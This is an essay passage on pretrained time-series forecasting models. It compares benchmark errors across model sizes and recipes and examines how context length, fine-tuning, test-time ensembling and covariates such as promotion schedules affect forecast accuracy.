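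Language modelling had a similar gap until 2022, when DeepMind trained more than 400 models with different combinations of size and data for its Chinchilla study. It concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and that most large models of the time were too big for their training data. For forecasting, Yao and colleagues varied size and data separately, testing sizes up to about 100 million parameters. Datadog varied size widely but data very little. A Chinchilla-style grid for forecasters would need to use u-μP or tune each size separately, and to report errors as well as ranks. It would show whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on parameters or on more varied series.

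## Small models that match or beat large ones

In October 2026 a forecaster with 28 million parameters had a lower error on GIFT-Eval than the largest Toto 2.0, which has 2.45 billion. The smaller model belongs to Mistral's Timestral family. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, list the scores of about 35 pretrained models as of 15 October. The table shows the leading zero-shot models and all four Timestral sizes, with errors relative to seasonal naive:

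| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral | Mistral | October 2026 | 209 million | 0.4460 | 0.6575 |
| Timestral | Mistral | October 2026 | 123 million | 0.4476 | 0.6589 |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | by October 2026 | 256 million | 0.4520 | 0.6608 |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | August 2026 | 331 million | 0.4557 | 0.6668 |
| Timestral | Mistral | October 2026 | 28 million | 0.4610 | 0.6780 |
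| Granite PatchTST-FM | IBM | September 2026 | 385 million | 0.4672 | 0.6846 |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | September 2026 | 256 million | 0.4738 | 0.6865 |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog | May 2026 | 2.45 billion | 0.4759 | 0.6956 |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | July 2026 | 82.5 million | 0.4781 | 0.6973 |
| Timestral | Mistral | October 2026 | 5 million | 0.4789 | 0.7049 |

A few other entries, such as Lingjiang2.0 (0.4565) and EXAONE-Forecast (0.4600), would also place in the upper half, but Petralia and colleagues don't give their sizes.

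Mistral reports that its 209-million-parameter model also comes first on TIME and fev-bench, and that it beats each of the main rivals on most individual tasks. Its 123-million-parameter model comes second on every measure. Small models also need much less computing power. By Mistral's timings, a company that forecasts 100,000 series every 15 minutes would need 32 processor cores for the largest Timestral and two for the smallest, whose error is about 7% higher.

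t0-beta beats the largest Toto by 0.4% on GIFT-Eval, but its CRPS is 2.9% worse on TIME, where the data is less familiar. Toto's size probably doesn't explain its lead on TIME, since the 313-million-parameter Toto also beats t0-beta there.

### Growing a model or changing its recipe

Most families do improve with size. The MASE scores below are again from GIFT-Eval, and Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reverso*, collected those for the first four families:

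| Family | Smallest and largest model | MASE of smallest | MASE of largest | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai, first version | 14 million, 311 million | 0.946 | 0.875 | 1.7% |
| YingLong | 6 million, 300 million | 0.880 | 0.798 | 1.7% |
| Xihe | 9.5 million, 1.5 billion | 0.766 | 0.711 | 1.0% |
| Reverso | 0.2 million, 2.6 million | 0.757 | 0.706 | 1.9% |
| Toto 2.0 | 4 million, 2.45 billion | 0.757 | 0.696 | 0.9% |
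| Timestral | 5 million, 209 million | 0.705 | 0.658 | 1.3% |

Each family gains 7% to 9% between its smallest and largest model, but the gaps between families are much wider. The smallest Reverso has 200,000 parameters and beats the largest YingLong, which has 1,500 times as many.

Models of about the same size differ just as widely. The versions of Sundial, Chronos-2 and Timestral with 119 to 128 million parameters have CRPS scores of 0.559, 0.485 and 0.448. The 5-million-parameter Timestral has an 8.6% lower CRPS than the 4-million-parameter Toto 2.0. With its own recipe, Datadog needed about 600 times as many parameters to lower Toto 2.0's CRPS by a similar amount, 9.2%.

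The cleanest example comes from The Forecasting Company, which had a successor to t0-beta within a month of releasing it. The successor, t0-gamma, has a 4.6% lower CRPS with the same 256 million parameters. On TIME, Moirai 2.0 scores 0.5885 with 11 million parameters, almost the same as Timer-S1, which scores 0.5886 with 8.3 billion.

### How Reverso forecasts with 2.6 million parameters

Reverso, from February 2026, is the most striking small model. The largest of its three versions has 2.6 million parameters and a GIFT-Eval MASE of 0.706, compared with 0.705 for TimesFM-2.5, which has about 200 million parameters, and 0.711 for Xihe-Max, which has 1.5 billion. Training Reverso took 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The 0.706 slightly overstates its accuracy, since four full training runs with different random seeds scored between 0.710 and 0.713, but that is still level with Xihe-Max.

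Reverso takes the history as individual values rather than patches. Its input is the last 2,048 values plus three coarser views of the same length: every second value of the last 4,096, every fourth of the last 8,192 and every eighth of the last 16,384. For a series recorded every five minutes, this covers one week at full resolution and eight weeks at lower resolution.

The eight layers alternate between two types. A long convolution computes a weighted sum of past values, with one learned weight for one step back, another for two steps back, and so on up to 2,048. A DeltaNet layer moves along the series and keeps a small matrix S as its memory. At each step it computes a key k, a value v and a number β between 0 and 1 from the input, and updates the memory:

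S_new = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

If k has length 1, looking up k in the new memory gives

S_new k = (1 − β) × Sk + β × v

This is exponential smoothing. The value stored under that key moves a fraction β of the way toward the new one. If training produces a similar key every Monday at nine, the layer keeps a running average for that hour, much like the seasonal part of a classical model. Because the keys are learned, the layer can also track patterns unrelated to the calendar. A last layer uses attention to turn the result into the next 48 values, and longer forecasts repeat the process.

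Fu and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in the smallest model's weights and memory. Some convolution weights concentrated on the most recent values, and others smoothed over a few hundred steps. Parts of the DeltaNet memory followed periodic signals, while other parts drifted slowly. Fu and colleagues suggest that the convolutions learn about position and the DeltaNet layers about cycles, but their evidence is a few plots.

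A plausible reason a network this small can do this is that a forecaster has little to memorise. A language model needs parameters to store facts that are not in its prompt, such as the capital of Peru. Most of what a forecaster needs (the level, the cycles, the usual size of the noise) is in the history it receives, so it mainly needs good routines for extracting that information. The copying rule that beat every pretrained model on chaotic systems had no learned parameters.

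Reverso also relies on some hand-engineering at forecast time. A short program looks for a single dominant cycle in the history and thins out the data if that cycle is too long for the network's window. For a cycle of 4,000 steps, it keeps every fifteenth value, so nearly eight cycles fit. Reverso also makes a second forecast with the series turned upside down and averages the two results.

It still lags behind larger models on short series, according to Fu and colleagues. It predicts only a single value per step, and a version with a retrained output layer for quantiles had a CRPS of 0.499, worse than TiRex's 0.489. The best models of October 2026 are clearly ahead, with the largest Timestral's MASE about 7% lower. Other researchers are also building forecasters from linear recurrences, the group of methods that includes DeltaNet, as in *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (November 2026).

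### Where the gains since 2024 came from

The largest model of the first Moirai family, from 2024, had 311 million parameters and a MASE of 0.875. The largest Timestral has a third fewer parameters and a 25% lower MASE, so size explains none of the difference between them. The best evidence on what does explain such gains comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a recipe and train the model again. Fu and colleagues ran several, some on a reduced training set, which is why the starting scores differ:

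| Part of Reverso | MASE with it | MASE without it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | 0.738 | 0.786 |
| Convolution and DeltaNet layers (replaced by attention) | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| All data augmentation, such as flipping or mixing series | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| Attention in the output layer | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| Cycle detection at forecast time | 0.706 | 0.719 |
| Coarser views of the history | 0.706 | 0.711 |

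Synthetic data made the largest difference, although Reverso used only a small share of it. Other developers have also turned to synthetic series, which made up 10% of the training mix for Chronos, 20% for the first TimesFM, about a third for TiRex, 57.5% for Toto 2.0 and all of Timestral's pretraining. A version of Chronos-2 trained without real data did only slightly worse than the released one. But training only on synthetic data doesn't guarantee a good model. TempoPFN, which was trained this way and has 38 million parameters, has a CRPS of 0.533, so the quality of the generator and Timestral's later training on real data probably matter a lot.

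Moirai 2.0 gained even more from switching to the quantile loss, according to Salesforce's ablation, than Reverso did from synthetic data. Nearly all the leading models now train on quantiles, so few can still improve by making this switch.

The evidence on decoding is less direct. In *t0*, the 102-million-parameter t0-alpha ranks 12th of 17 models on GIFT-Eval's short horizons, 9th on the medium ones and 6th on the long ones. It forecasts up to 1,024 steps in a single pass, which should help most at long range. Timestral changes how a network is trained for single-pass forecasting. When Toto 2.0 is trained to forecast three patches ahead, it hides the two patches in between, and they stay hidden from every later forecast in the same training sequence. Timestral gives each forecast its own blank tokens and leaves the real values visible, which roughly doubles the number of tokens in training.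 Petralia and colleagues name this as one of three main ingredients but don't test any of them separately, so nobody outside Mistral can tell how much each contributed.

Covariates can't account for much of the progress on GIFT-Eval, because few of its series have any and t0 doesn't use them there. They matter far more on fev-bench, where even the smallest Timestral model beats every Toto 2.0 model.

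Architecture seems to matter mainly at small sizes, which roughly fits the argument in Sutton's essay. IBM's PatchTST-FM is a generic transformer built from established parts and public data, and Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that it matched or beat specialised models on GIFT-Eval and TIME. The first version has about 260 million parameters, according to IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*, and a MASE of 0.707. Reverso gets the same score with a hundredth of the parameters, but the two models also differ in training data and loss. IBM has also built a small specialised model, the 18-million-parameter FlowState-r1.1, which IBM Research reported led GIFT-Eval for point forecasts among replicable zero-shot models with no leakage.

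The 25% can't be divided among these contributions. Removing any single augmentation method from Reverso raised its MASE by at most 0.002, but removing all six raised it by 0.017. The methods have overlapping effects, so removing only one makes it look nearly useless. The same could easily be true of losses, data and decoding.

### Immature recipes or little left to learn

One explanation for the strong small models is that developers still train forecasters badly. If so, large networks are wasting capacity, and greater size will improve accuracy once training recipes improve. Petralia and colleagues lean this way, and say that the gain from 123 to 209 million parameters justifies training larger models. The other explanation is that most of what is predictable in these series is simple, so a few million parameters can capture it and the remaining error is noise. Fu and colleagues take a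 position in between, and think that both a network's size and how it uses its capacity limit accuracy on many tasks in current benchmarks.

Results on GIFT-Eval give some support to the idea that little removable error is left. Timestral's MASE fell by 1.6% per doubling of parameters between 5 and 28 million, but by only about 0.3% per doubling between 123 and 209 million. However, Toto 2.0 led the benchmark earlier in the year, and by October a model with a twelfth of its parameters had a 6.3% lower CRPS. The noise floor can't be higher than the lowest error any model has reached, so at least 6% of Toto's error was removable.

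The same reasoning applies to parts of a benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares models on eight structural features of time series, and TimesFM-3 comes first on at least five of them in every set of tests. But for one feature, at GIFT-Eval's medium horizons, TimesFM-3's error relative to seasonal naive is 0.710, while Chronos-2's is 0.608. TimesFM-3 could therefore cut its error there by at least 14%, unless Chronos-2's lead is due to chance on a small number of tasks.

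Larger models have a clearer advantage on industrial data. Mistral ran its models on IND-Eval, a benchmark of 187 tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport. Going from 28 to 209 million parameters cut the MASE by 6.6%, compared with 3.0% on GIFT-Eval, and the last step, from 123 to 209 million, still cut it by 2.6%. IND-Eval has more finely sampled data and more related series to forecast together, which may give a larger network more to learn. The benefit of size therefore probably depends on the data, and GIFT-Eval may be a poor benchmark for measuring it.

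When the best possible forecast for a test series is known, any error above that forecast's error comes from the model. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) uses such series, including simple trends, repeating signals and series that follow a leading indicator, where a near-perfect forecast should be easy. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto often missed these patterns. Noise can't explain these failures, but the results don't show whether larger versions of the same models would do better. Running all five Toto sizes on the set would be an easy way to find out. If the errors shrink steadily with size, the models lacked capacity, but if all five fail alike, the cause is more likely the training data or the design.

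A test that needs more compute would be to train a model with Timestral's recipe at 2.45 billion parameters, the size of the largest Toto. If MASE on GIFT-Eval kept falling at the family's average rate, the larger model's MASE would be about 4.5% lower than the current model's. At the rate of the last step up in size, it would be only 1% lower.

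## What longer histories, fine-tuning and extra computing add

A company that uses a pretrained model can improve its forecasts without switching to a bigger model. It can give the model a longer history, fine-tune it on the company's own data, or run it many times and combine the results.

A longer history and fine-tuning both help the model estimate the rule that a series follows. Suppose a shop's bread sales form a first-order autoregressive series, meaning that each day's difference from normal sales equals φ times the previous day's difference, plus random noise. If φ is 0.5 and the shop sold 20 loaves more than normal today, the best forecast for tomorrow is 10 more than normal. Someone who knows φ needs only today's figure to make this forecast, but estimating φ takes many pairs of consecutive days.

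Training on the series can store φ in the network's weights, so the network can then forecast from a very short input. A frozen pretrained model has to infer φ from the history it receives, and it has to do this again for each forecast because its estimate exists only in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for that input.

### Why more history helps, and then stops helping

If the noise has variance σ², no forecast of the bread series can have an expected squared error below σ². Estimating φ from n past days raises the error to about σ² × (1 + 1/n), which is 1% above the minimum with 100 days of history and 0.1% with 1,000.

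Most real series have more to estimate. A web server with a daily cycle, measured every five minutes, has 288 levels, one for each time slot. Averaging each level over the past d days gives a squared error of σ² × (1 + 1/d), so getting within 10% of the minimum error, σ², takes ten days, or 2,880 values. A good model needs fewer because it treats neighbouring levels as similar.

A pretrained model also has to infer from the history what kind of series it is forecasting. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (Butera, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes the best possible forecast as an average over all the rules that could have produced the history, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose each value is φ times the previous one plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and φ is 0.9 in half of all series and −0.9 in the other half. If the model is given only the latest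 value, 2, the two rules give forecasts of 1.8 and −1.8, and the best forecast is their average, 0. One earlier value of 1.8 makes φ = 0.9 about 650 times as likely as φ = −0.9, and the forecast moves almost all the way to 1.8. A good forecast therefore needs at least two values, even though each value depends only on the one before it. Butera and colleagues prove more generally that if the next value depends on the last P values, and those values don't show which rule applies, a model needs more than P values to reach the lowest possible error.

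One test gave Moirai 2.0 and another pretrained model, Timer-XL, the latest 24 values plus an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four datasets, which covered traffic, energy and climate, lengthening the older stretch helped about as much as lengthening an ordinary, unbroken history. The old values were probably too distant to affect the next day directly, so their main use must have been to help the models identify the series.

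Pretraining on many kinds of series makes identification harder. Butera and colleagues found that the pretrained models needed much longer histories to match PatchTST, a small transformer trained on each dataset alone.

For a model trained on a single dataset, a longer history can make forecasts worse. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) splits the error into two parts. The error that a perfect forecaster would make with the same history falls as the history grows. The error from learning with limited data rises, because longer inputs give the model more to fit and the dataset contains fewer independent examples. For example, a record of 10,000 hours holds about 100 separate stretches of 100 hours but only ten of 1,000 hours.

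Experiments by Shi and colleagues confirmed that the best history length grows with the amount of training data, but it also depends on the series. A linear model did best with fewer than 30 past values on exchange rates and more than 300 on readings from an electricity transformer, even when trained on only 11% of the transformer dataset. They did not test pretrained models, which can learn from other series how to use long histories and probably suffer less from this problem.

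### Where the gains run out

The scaling law of Dai and colleagues has a saturation length at which more history stops reducing the error:

L* = exp((0.362 + 0.00185 log N) / 0.0444)

N is the number of parameters in millions. The formula gives about 3,700 steps for a model with 4 million parameters and 4,800 for one with 2.5 billion, so a model about 600 times as large can use only about 30% more history.

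Before that point, using a longer history is an easy way to reduce error. For a model with 200 million parameters, the law implies that going from 128 to 512 past values cuts error by 16%, and going from 512 to 4,096 cuts it by nearly 10% more. The second reduction is about as large as the one from replacing the 4-million-parameter Toto 2.0 with the 2.5-billion-parameter version. Direct measurements on eight models and 12 tasks with long records also show the gains shrinking. Error fell by 3.5% between 1,024 and 2,048 steps and by 1.3% between 2,048 and 4,096, then rose slightly with longer histories.

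The saturation length is a rough average over very different series. It corresponds to about two weeks of five-minute readings, five to seven months of hourly readings, or more than ten years of daily ones. A shop with two years of daily sales has about 730 values, far below the saturation length, so the length of its records limits its forecasts. Saturation may come partly from how developers train the models. Toto 2.0 was trained on windows of 4,096 values, and only nine of the 21 models in the study accept 8,192. Models trained on longer histories might keep improving beyond the saturation length.

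Pretrained models also don't seem to use all the information in the history they receive. Dai and colleagues generated artificial series under pairs of opposite rules, such as φ = 0.3 and φ = −0.3, with the last 96 values identical under both, so only the earlier values could reveal the rule. A statistical calculation given everything except the sign identified the sign almost perfectly from 512 values, even for the weakest rules. With 2,048 values, forecasts from TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 still missed the best possible forecast by 13% to 26% of a naive forecast's error. Noise can't explain these misses because the test compared the models with the best possible forecast rather than with the noisy outcome. However, the calculation had a large advantage because it only had to choose between two rules.

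They also tested whether the model's activations hold the rule in a reusable form. They recorded how an intermediate layer of TimesFM 2.5 changed when the model received 512 values of a series instead of 96, then added this change to the model's computation on a different series with the same rule and only 96 values. The average error fell by 7.5%, and changes taken from series with the same rule worked better than those from series with the opposite rule. The same transfer had almost no effect on Chronos-2, although a related test that erased the information and then restored it worked on both models.

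### Copying from the past

Accuracy is much less likely to level off after a few thousand steps of history when a series has almost no noise. On the chaotic systems tested by Zhang and Gilpin, a simple rule that finds the most similar earlier stretch and copies what followed it beat every pretrained model, and it kept improving as the history grew. It used about a millionth of the computing that Chronos needed.

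A chaotic system moves around within a limited region called its attractor. A longer history covers this region more densely, so the closest earlier match gets closer and copying what followed it gives a more accurate forecast. In theory, the one-step error shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the history and d is the attractor's dimension, which need not be a whole number. If d is 2, halving the error takes four times as much history, and if d is 4, it takes 16 times as much. The measured rates across systems followed this prediction fairly closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

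Copying therefore works best on systems with few dimensions, little noise and long records. It also assumes that the system will keep behaving as it has, so the simple version would fail on a series with a steady upward drift. Chronos's advantage on short histories may come from its ability to continue a local trend. On turbulence, Moirai 2.0 and Time-MoE had slightly lower errors than copying, but the results varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. Zhang and Gilpin propose copying as a baseline rather than a replacement for pretrained models, because a large model that does worse than copying has not made full use of the history it was given.

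### Fine-tuning

On 23 tasks, Dai and colleagues compared small models trained on each series' history with frozen pretrained models that received the same history as input. The small models, DLinear (a linear model) and PatchTST, were trained on between 1,024 and 8,192 past values of each series. More history helped both. At a horizon of 96 steps, DLinear's error relative to seasonal naive was 1.042 with the shortest history and 0.931 with the longest, while PatchTST's error dropped by about 6%, to 0.833. Nine frozen models still did better on average at every length and horizon, but PatchTST narrowed the gap as the history grew.

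This comparison was somewhat unfair to the small models, which were given only the last 96 values for each forecast. In a separate experiment, giving PatchTST 512 values lowered its error by 5% to 7%.

Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned TimesFM 2.5 on each task, which combines both ways of learning. It cut the average error by 14.7%, but the gain depended heavily on how much history the model saw when it made the forecast:

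| Past values shown | Error before fine-tuning | Error after fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.043 | 0.826 | 21% |
| 512 | 0.804 | 0.749 | 7% |

With 96 values, the frozen model did worse than seasonal naive, probably because the input was too short to identify the series. Fine-tuning stored some of the missing information in the weights, so it helped most when the input was short. The 7% figure is more relevant to most users, because few would give a pretrained model only 96 values if they had thousands. Even 7% may overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, since the scaling law implies that the frozen model could cut its error by nearly 10% if given 4,096 values instead of 512. Fine-tuning could still be worthwhile for a company that makes millions of forecasts and wants short inputs to save computation.

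Other studies disagree about how reliably fine-tuning improves forecasts. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over zero-shot forecasts. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) tested LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA beat the zero-shot forecast on 16 of 30 datasets, with a median gain of 0.6%. It was more than 5% better on three datasets and more than 5% worse on 11. Fine-tuning all the weights beat the zero-shot forecast on only nine. With 5% or less of the training data, it sometimes failed badly, and one version of Moirai had a MASE above 20 on hospital data, compared with 1.22 without fine-tuning.

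Series length probably explains much of the disagreement. LoRA did the most damage on short series, where a network can easily fit the noise in a few dozen values. Dai and colleagues trained on at least 4,096 values per series. They also kept the original model whenever it did better on validation data, which rules out many bad results. Their fine-tuned model was better on 20 tasks, unchanged on two and worse on one.

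### More computing at prediction time

Language models often give better answers when they produce many attempts and pick one. In *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four pretrained forecasters. They made up to 128 forecasts per series, often after slightly altering the history, for instance by adding noise. They reported improvements of up to about 50%.

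Some of their scores come from picking the forecast closest to the true outcome, which nobody can do in advance. Their usable method takes the median of the forecasts, and it stopped improving at around 32 forecasts. They also often compared it with a single random forecast from Chronos, whose normal output already summarises many samples. TimesFM 2.5 gives a fairer test because it always makes the same forecast from the same history. Taking the median of 64 forecasts from altered histories cut its squared error by 4% on transformer data, 2% on electricity and 0.2% on traffic. Some alterations made the forecasts noticeably worse, especially adding values to the end of the history, where the most recent information is.

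Averaging forecasts can help when they err in opposite directions, but adding a poor forecast can easily increase the error. The squared error of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. Suppose the bakery sells 50 loaves and two models forecast 46 and 56. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, with a mean of 26. Subtracting a quarter of 10² leaves 1, the squared error of the average forecast, 51. If the second model had forecast 36, the average would be 41, with a squared error of 81, compared with 16 for the first model alone.

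The weights therefore matter. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) generated candidates by altering the history, adding small trained corrections and retrieving similar stretches from the past. Combining them with equal weights cut squared error by 3.5% on average across six datasets and six forecasting models. Weights learned from earlier data cut it by 6.4% and helped in 420 of 432 settings. Mean absolute error fell by only 1.2%, so most of the benefit probably came from avoiding large misses. The corrections and weights also had to be trained on data from the target task, so the method is partly fine-tuning.

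*A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose between candidate forecasts without knowing the future or training anything. The method alters the history in several ways, for instance by dropping its older half or replacing values with day-to-day changes. It then makes forecasts from each version at earlier dates and compares them with what happened. Finally, it averages the original forecast with the forecasts from up to three versions that beat the unaltered history.

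This improved all four models tested on all three benchmarks. MASE fell by 0.5% to 1.0% on GIFT-Eval, 1.3% to 5.0% on fev-bench and 1.7% to 5.9% on BOOM. On BOOM, the 313-million-parameter Toto 2.0 reached a lower MASE than the 2.5-billion-parameter version, though the larger model's CRPS was slightly better. The selection step was essential, since averaging all the altered versions of Chronos-2's input raised its GIFT-Eval error by 5%. The gains are modest given that the method took 2.3 to 9.5 times as much computing as a single forecast on GIFT-Eval.

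On 53 GIFT-Eval tasks, Choudhry and colleagues' method cut CRPS by 0.4% to 1.3%, while choosing the best version for every forecast with hindsight cut it by 17% to 19%. They see much of this gap as room for better selection methods, but a good part of it is probably luck. If twenty people guess tomorrow's sales at random around the same number, one will usually come close, but that doesn't help predict who will be closest the next day. Past performance predicted fairly well which versions would work for a whole dataset, with a median rank correlation of 0.63, but the correlation was only 0.25 for individual forecasts.

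Search works well in chess because a program can use the rules to determine whether it has won. A forecasting model can generate any number of candidate forecasts, but it can only check them against past data.

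## Information that is not in the series

Longer histories, fine-tuning and repeated forecasts all get more out of a series' own past, but they can't reveal that a supermarket will halve the price of bread next Friday, because past sales don't reflect that plan. Forecasters call such outside information a covariate, and they classify covariates mainly by whether their values are available for the forecast period. *CITRAS-FM* (2026), which presents a very small pretrained forecaster, further divides covariates known in advance into predetermined, planned and forecasted ones.

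| Kind of covariate | Example for a supermarket's bread sales | Values for the days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Past only | number of customers per day | unknown |
| Known in advance, predetermined | public holidays | exact |
| Known in advance, planned | promotion schedule | exact unless the plan changes |
| Known in advance, forecasted | weather forecast | available, with errors |
| Fixed attribute | the shop's size or town | same as before |
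| Text | a notice that the road outside will close | whatever a reader can infer |

Some covariates are categories, such as whether a machine is running, idle or under maintenance. Mistral's Timestral takes these directly, since numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would imply an order they don't have.

Many pretrained models don't even take the date as input. The network in *t0* receives values and their positions but no timestamps, so its forecast can't account for a Thursday being Christmas Day unless the user adds a holiday flag.

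### Why a forecast from history alone has an error floor

Let Y be bread sales on a future day, H the sales history, and X some outside information, such as the promotion schedule. A forecaster that uses only the history, whatever its design, is a function f(H). For a given history, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − f(H))² | H] = Var(Y | H) + (E[Y | H] − f(H))²

The second term is zero if the forecast equals the average outcome after such a history, and a bigger or better-trained network can bring it closer to zero. The first term doesn't contain f, so no change to the forecaster can reduce it. The law of total variance splits this term in two:

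Var(Y | H) = E[Var(Y | H, X) | H] + Var(E[Y | H, X] | H)

The first part is the variance that remains when the forecaster also has X. The second part measures how much expected sales vary with X for a given history. A forecaster that receives X can reduce its error to the first part, but one without X can't get below the sum of both, however many parameters it has.

Suppose the supermarket runs promotions on a random 10% of days, and each one adds 50 sales. The second part is then 50² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 225. A direct calculation gives the same number. The best forecast without the schedule adds 5 to every day's ordinary sales, so it is 5 too high on 90% of days and 45 too low on the other 10%. The average of these squared errors is 0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 45² = 225.

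If everyday noise contributes another 400, the squared error is 625 without the schedule and 400 with it. In units of sales, the typical error falls from 25 to 20, or by 20%. The scaling law fitted to 21 released models implies that making a model 600 times larger reduces error by about 9%, although it uses a different measure of error.

Knowing the promotion schedule also reduces the stock a shop needs on average. If the noise is normally distributed, a shop that doesn't know the schedule and wants enough bread on 90% of days has to stock about 38 loaves above ordinary sales every day. With the schedule, it needs about 26 extra on ordinary days and 76 on promotion days, an average of 31.

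The floor depends on how much the history reveals about X. If the shop ran the same number of promotions but only on Saturdays, 70% of Saturdays would have one, and a model could learn this from past sales. The extra error would be 2,500 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 525 on Saturdays and zero on other days, which averages 75 over the week. If promotions came exactly every tenth day, the extra error would be zero.

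Having the schedule helps only if the model can estimate a promotion's effect. After one past promotion, that estimate includes one day's noise, which adds 400 to the squared error on promotion days, or 40 averaged over all days. One past promotion is therefore enough to remove 185 of the 225, as long as the next promotion has the same effect.

### The autoregressive blindness bound

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in *Position*, which argues that different kinds of time series have too little in common for one universal model. They write that when outside interventions, such as a policy change or a market crash, drive a system, any model that relies only on past values has a strictly positive minimum error, proportional to the "magnitude and variance" of the intervention. They call this the autoregressive blindness bound and credit it to a 2024 paper by Zhijian Xu and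 colleagues, but give no formula or proof.

The law of total variance supports the core of this claim but shows that it needs more conditions. The minimum error is positive only if the intervention can't be fully predicted from the history, and promotions on every tenth day can be. The intervention must also keep varying. A permanent price cut may raise sales enormously, but it adds nothing to the error once it is part of the history. For promotions at random times, the minimum squared error grows with the square of the effect, so promotions that add 100 sales instead of 50 add 900 to it instead of 225.

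The bound applies as much to exponential smoothing, or to a small network trained on one shop's sales, as to a billion-parameter transformer, so it reaches beyond the models the paper targets. It also misses some of them, because it doesn't apply to a pretrained model that receives the promotion schedule, as several now can. The bound is a reason to supply better inputs, but gives little basis for choosing between a large and a small forecaster.

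Dai, Cai and colleagues anticipate the objection that the bound is a tautology, since a model can't account for something it never observes. They reply that the bound refutes an implicit belief that enough scale lets a model learn a stand-in for all possible future interventions. This seems partly right. A large model can learn how often promotions happen and how big they tend to be, and so raise its upper quantiles by the right amount, but it can't learn which day the next one falls on. Dai, Cai and colleagues care most about unique shocks, and a covariate might not help much with those either, because a model given a flag for the first pandemic lockdown would have had no earlier lockdown to learn from.

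The proposed remedy includes a new measure, time to recovery, which counts the steps after a sudden break until a model's error returns to its earlier average. A history-only model could do well on this measure by adapting quickly, so the measure tests something the bound doesn't address.

### How a network reads a promotion schedule

Earlier neural forecasters that accepted covariates needed their number fixed before training, so a new dataset usually required a new model. Pretrained models can take any number of covariates because they treat each one as another row of patches and use attention to pass information between rows.

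*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to use such information. Suppose a user supplies a year of bread sales, a promotion flag for the same year, and the flag for the next four weeks. The model puts sales and the flag in one group, as two rows, and cuts them into patches. It fills the unknown future sales with zeros and marks them as missing, but keeps the future flags. Its layers then alternate between attention within each row and group attention, which mixes patches from the same time across the rows of a group, much as in Toto 2.0.

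Group attention lets Chronos-2 use next week's promotion patch when it fills in the blank sales patch for that week. The earlier patches show how sales responded to past promotions, so the model can estimate the effect from the input without training on this shop's data. The user sets the groups, and putting each series in its own group makes Chronos-2 an ordinary single-series forecaster.

Google Research's *TimesFM-3* also alternates attention along time and across series. It accepts several target series together with covariates that have either past values only or both past and future values, and it forecasts in a single pass.

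Attention across rows can leak the future during training. *t0* trains on forecasts from every patch boundary at once, so a forecast made on Thursday must not use Saturday's sales. The sales row attends only backwards in time, but the row for a known covariate, such as a promotion, also attends forwards, since its future values are legitimate inputs. If the promotion row could attend to the sales row, Saturday's sales could pass into its Saturday patch, then into its Thursday patch, and from there into the Thursday forecast. *t0* prevents this by letting the sales row attend to the promotion row but not the reverse.

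### Forecasting as filling in a table

TabPFN-TS works more like the boosted trees of the M5 competition. It turns the series into a table with one row per day. The columns hold calendar features, such as the weekday and a running day count, plus any covariates, and the last column holds sales. TabPFN, a network pretrained to fill in missing table columns, reads the past rows and predicts sales for the future ones. According to *From Tables to Time* (2025), the 11-million-parameter network was trained only on synthetic tables unrelated to time and needs no further training. However, the method doesn't extrapolate linear growth, which matters for any expanding business.

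*The Arrow of Time*, a paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, argues that this approach fails in fundamental ways because it has no built-in notion of time, and proposes modifications. In the bread example, if a new office opened next door last week and sales rose by 20, a forecaster should give the last few days extra weight. But only the day count distinguishes the most recent rows in a plain table.

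Tabular models do seem good at using covariates. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that TabPFN-TS captured simple links between target and covariate better than Chronos-2, especially at short horizons. The two findings are compatible, because a method can be good at relating sales to price on the same day and poor at relating today's sales to yesterday's.

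### What covariates add

Turning on group attention raised Chronos-2's skill score by 4.1 points over all 100 tasks in Amazon's fev-bench. The skill score is the percentage reduction in error relative to seasonal naive. Leading models score in the 40s, so this cuts the remaining error by roughly 7%. The gain is measured partly on tasks with several target series and no covariates.

*t0* reports a cleaner comparison, which runs the same weights with and without covariates. Adding covariates raised skill by 6.3 points on the 30 tasks with covariates known in advance, and by 2.7 points on those with past-only covariates. Past-only covariates have less to offer because they help only if they move ahead of the target or reveal something about its present state. Yet TiRex, which ignores covariates, scores near the top of fev-bench. *t0* suggests that forecasting the target well from its own past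 may matter more than using covariates, or that the benchmark may not isolate skill with covariates very well.

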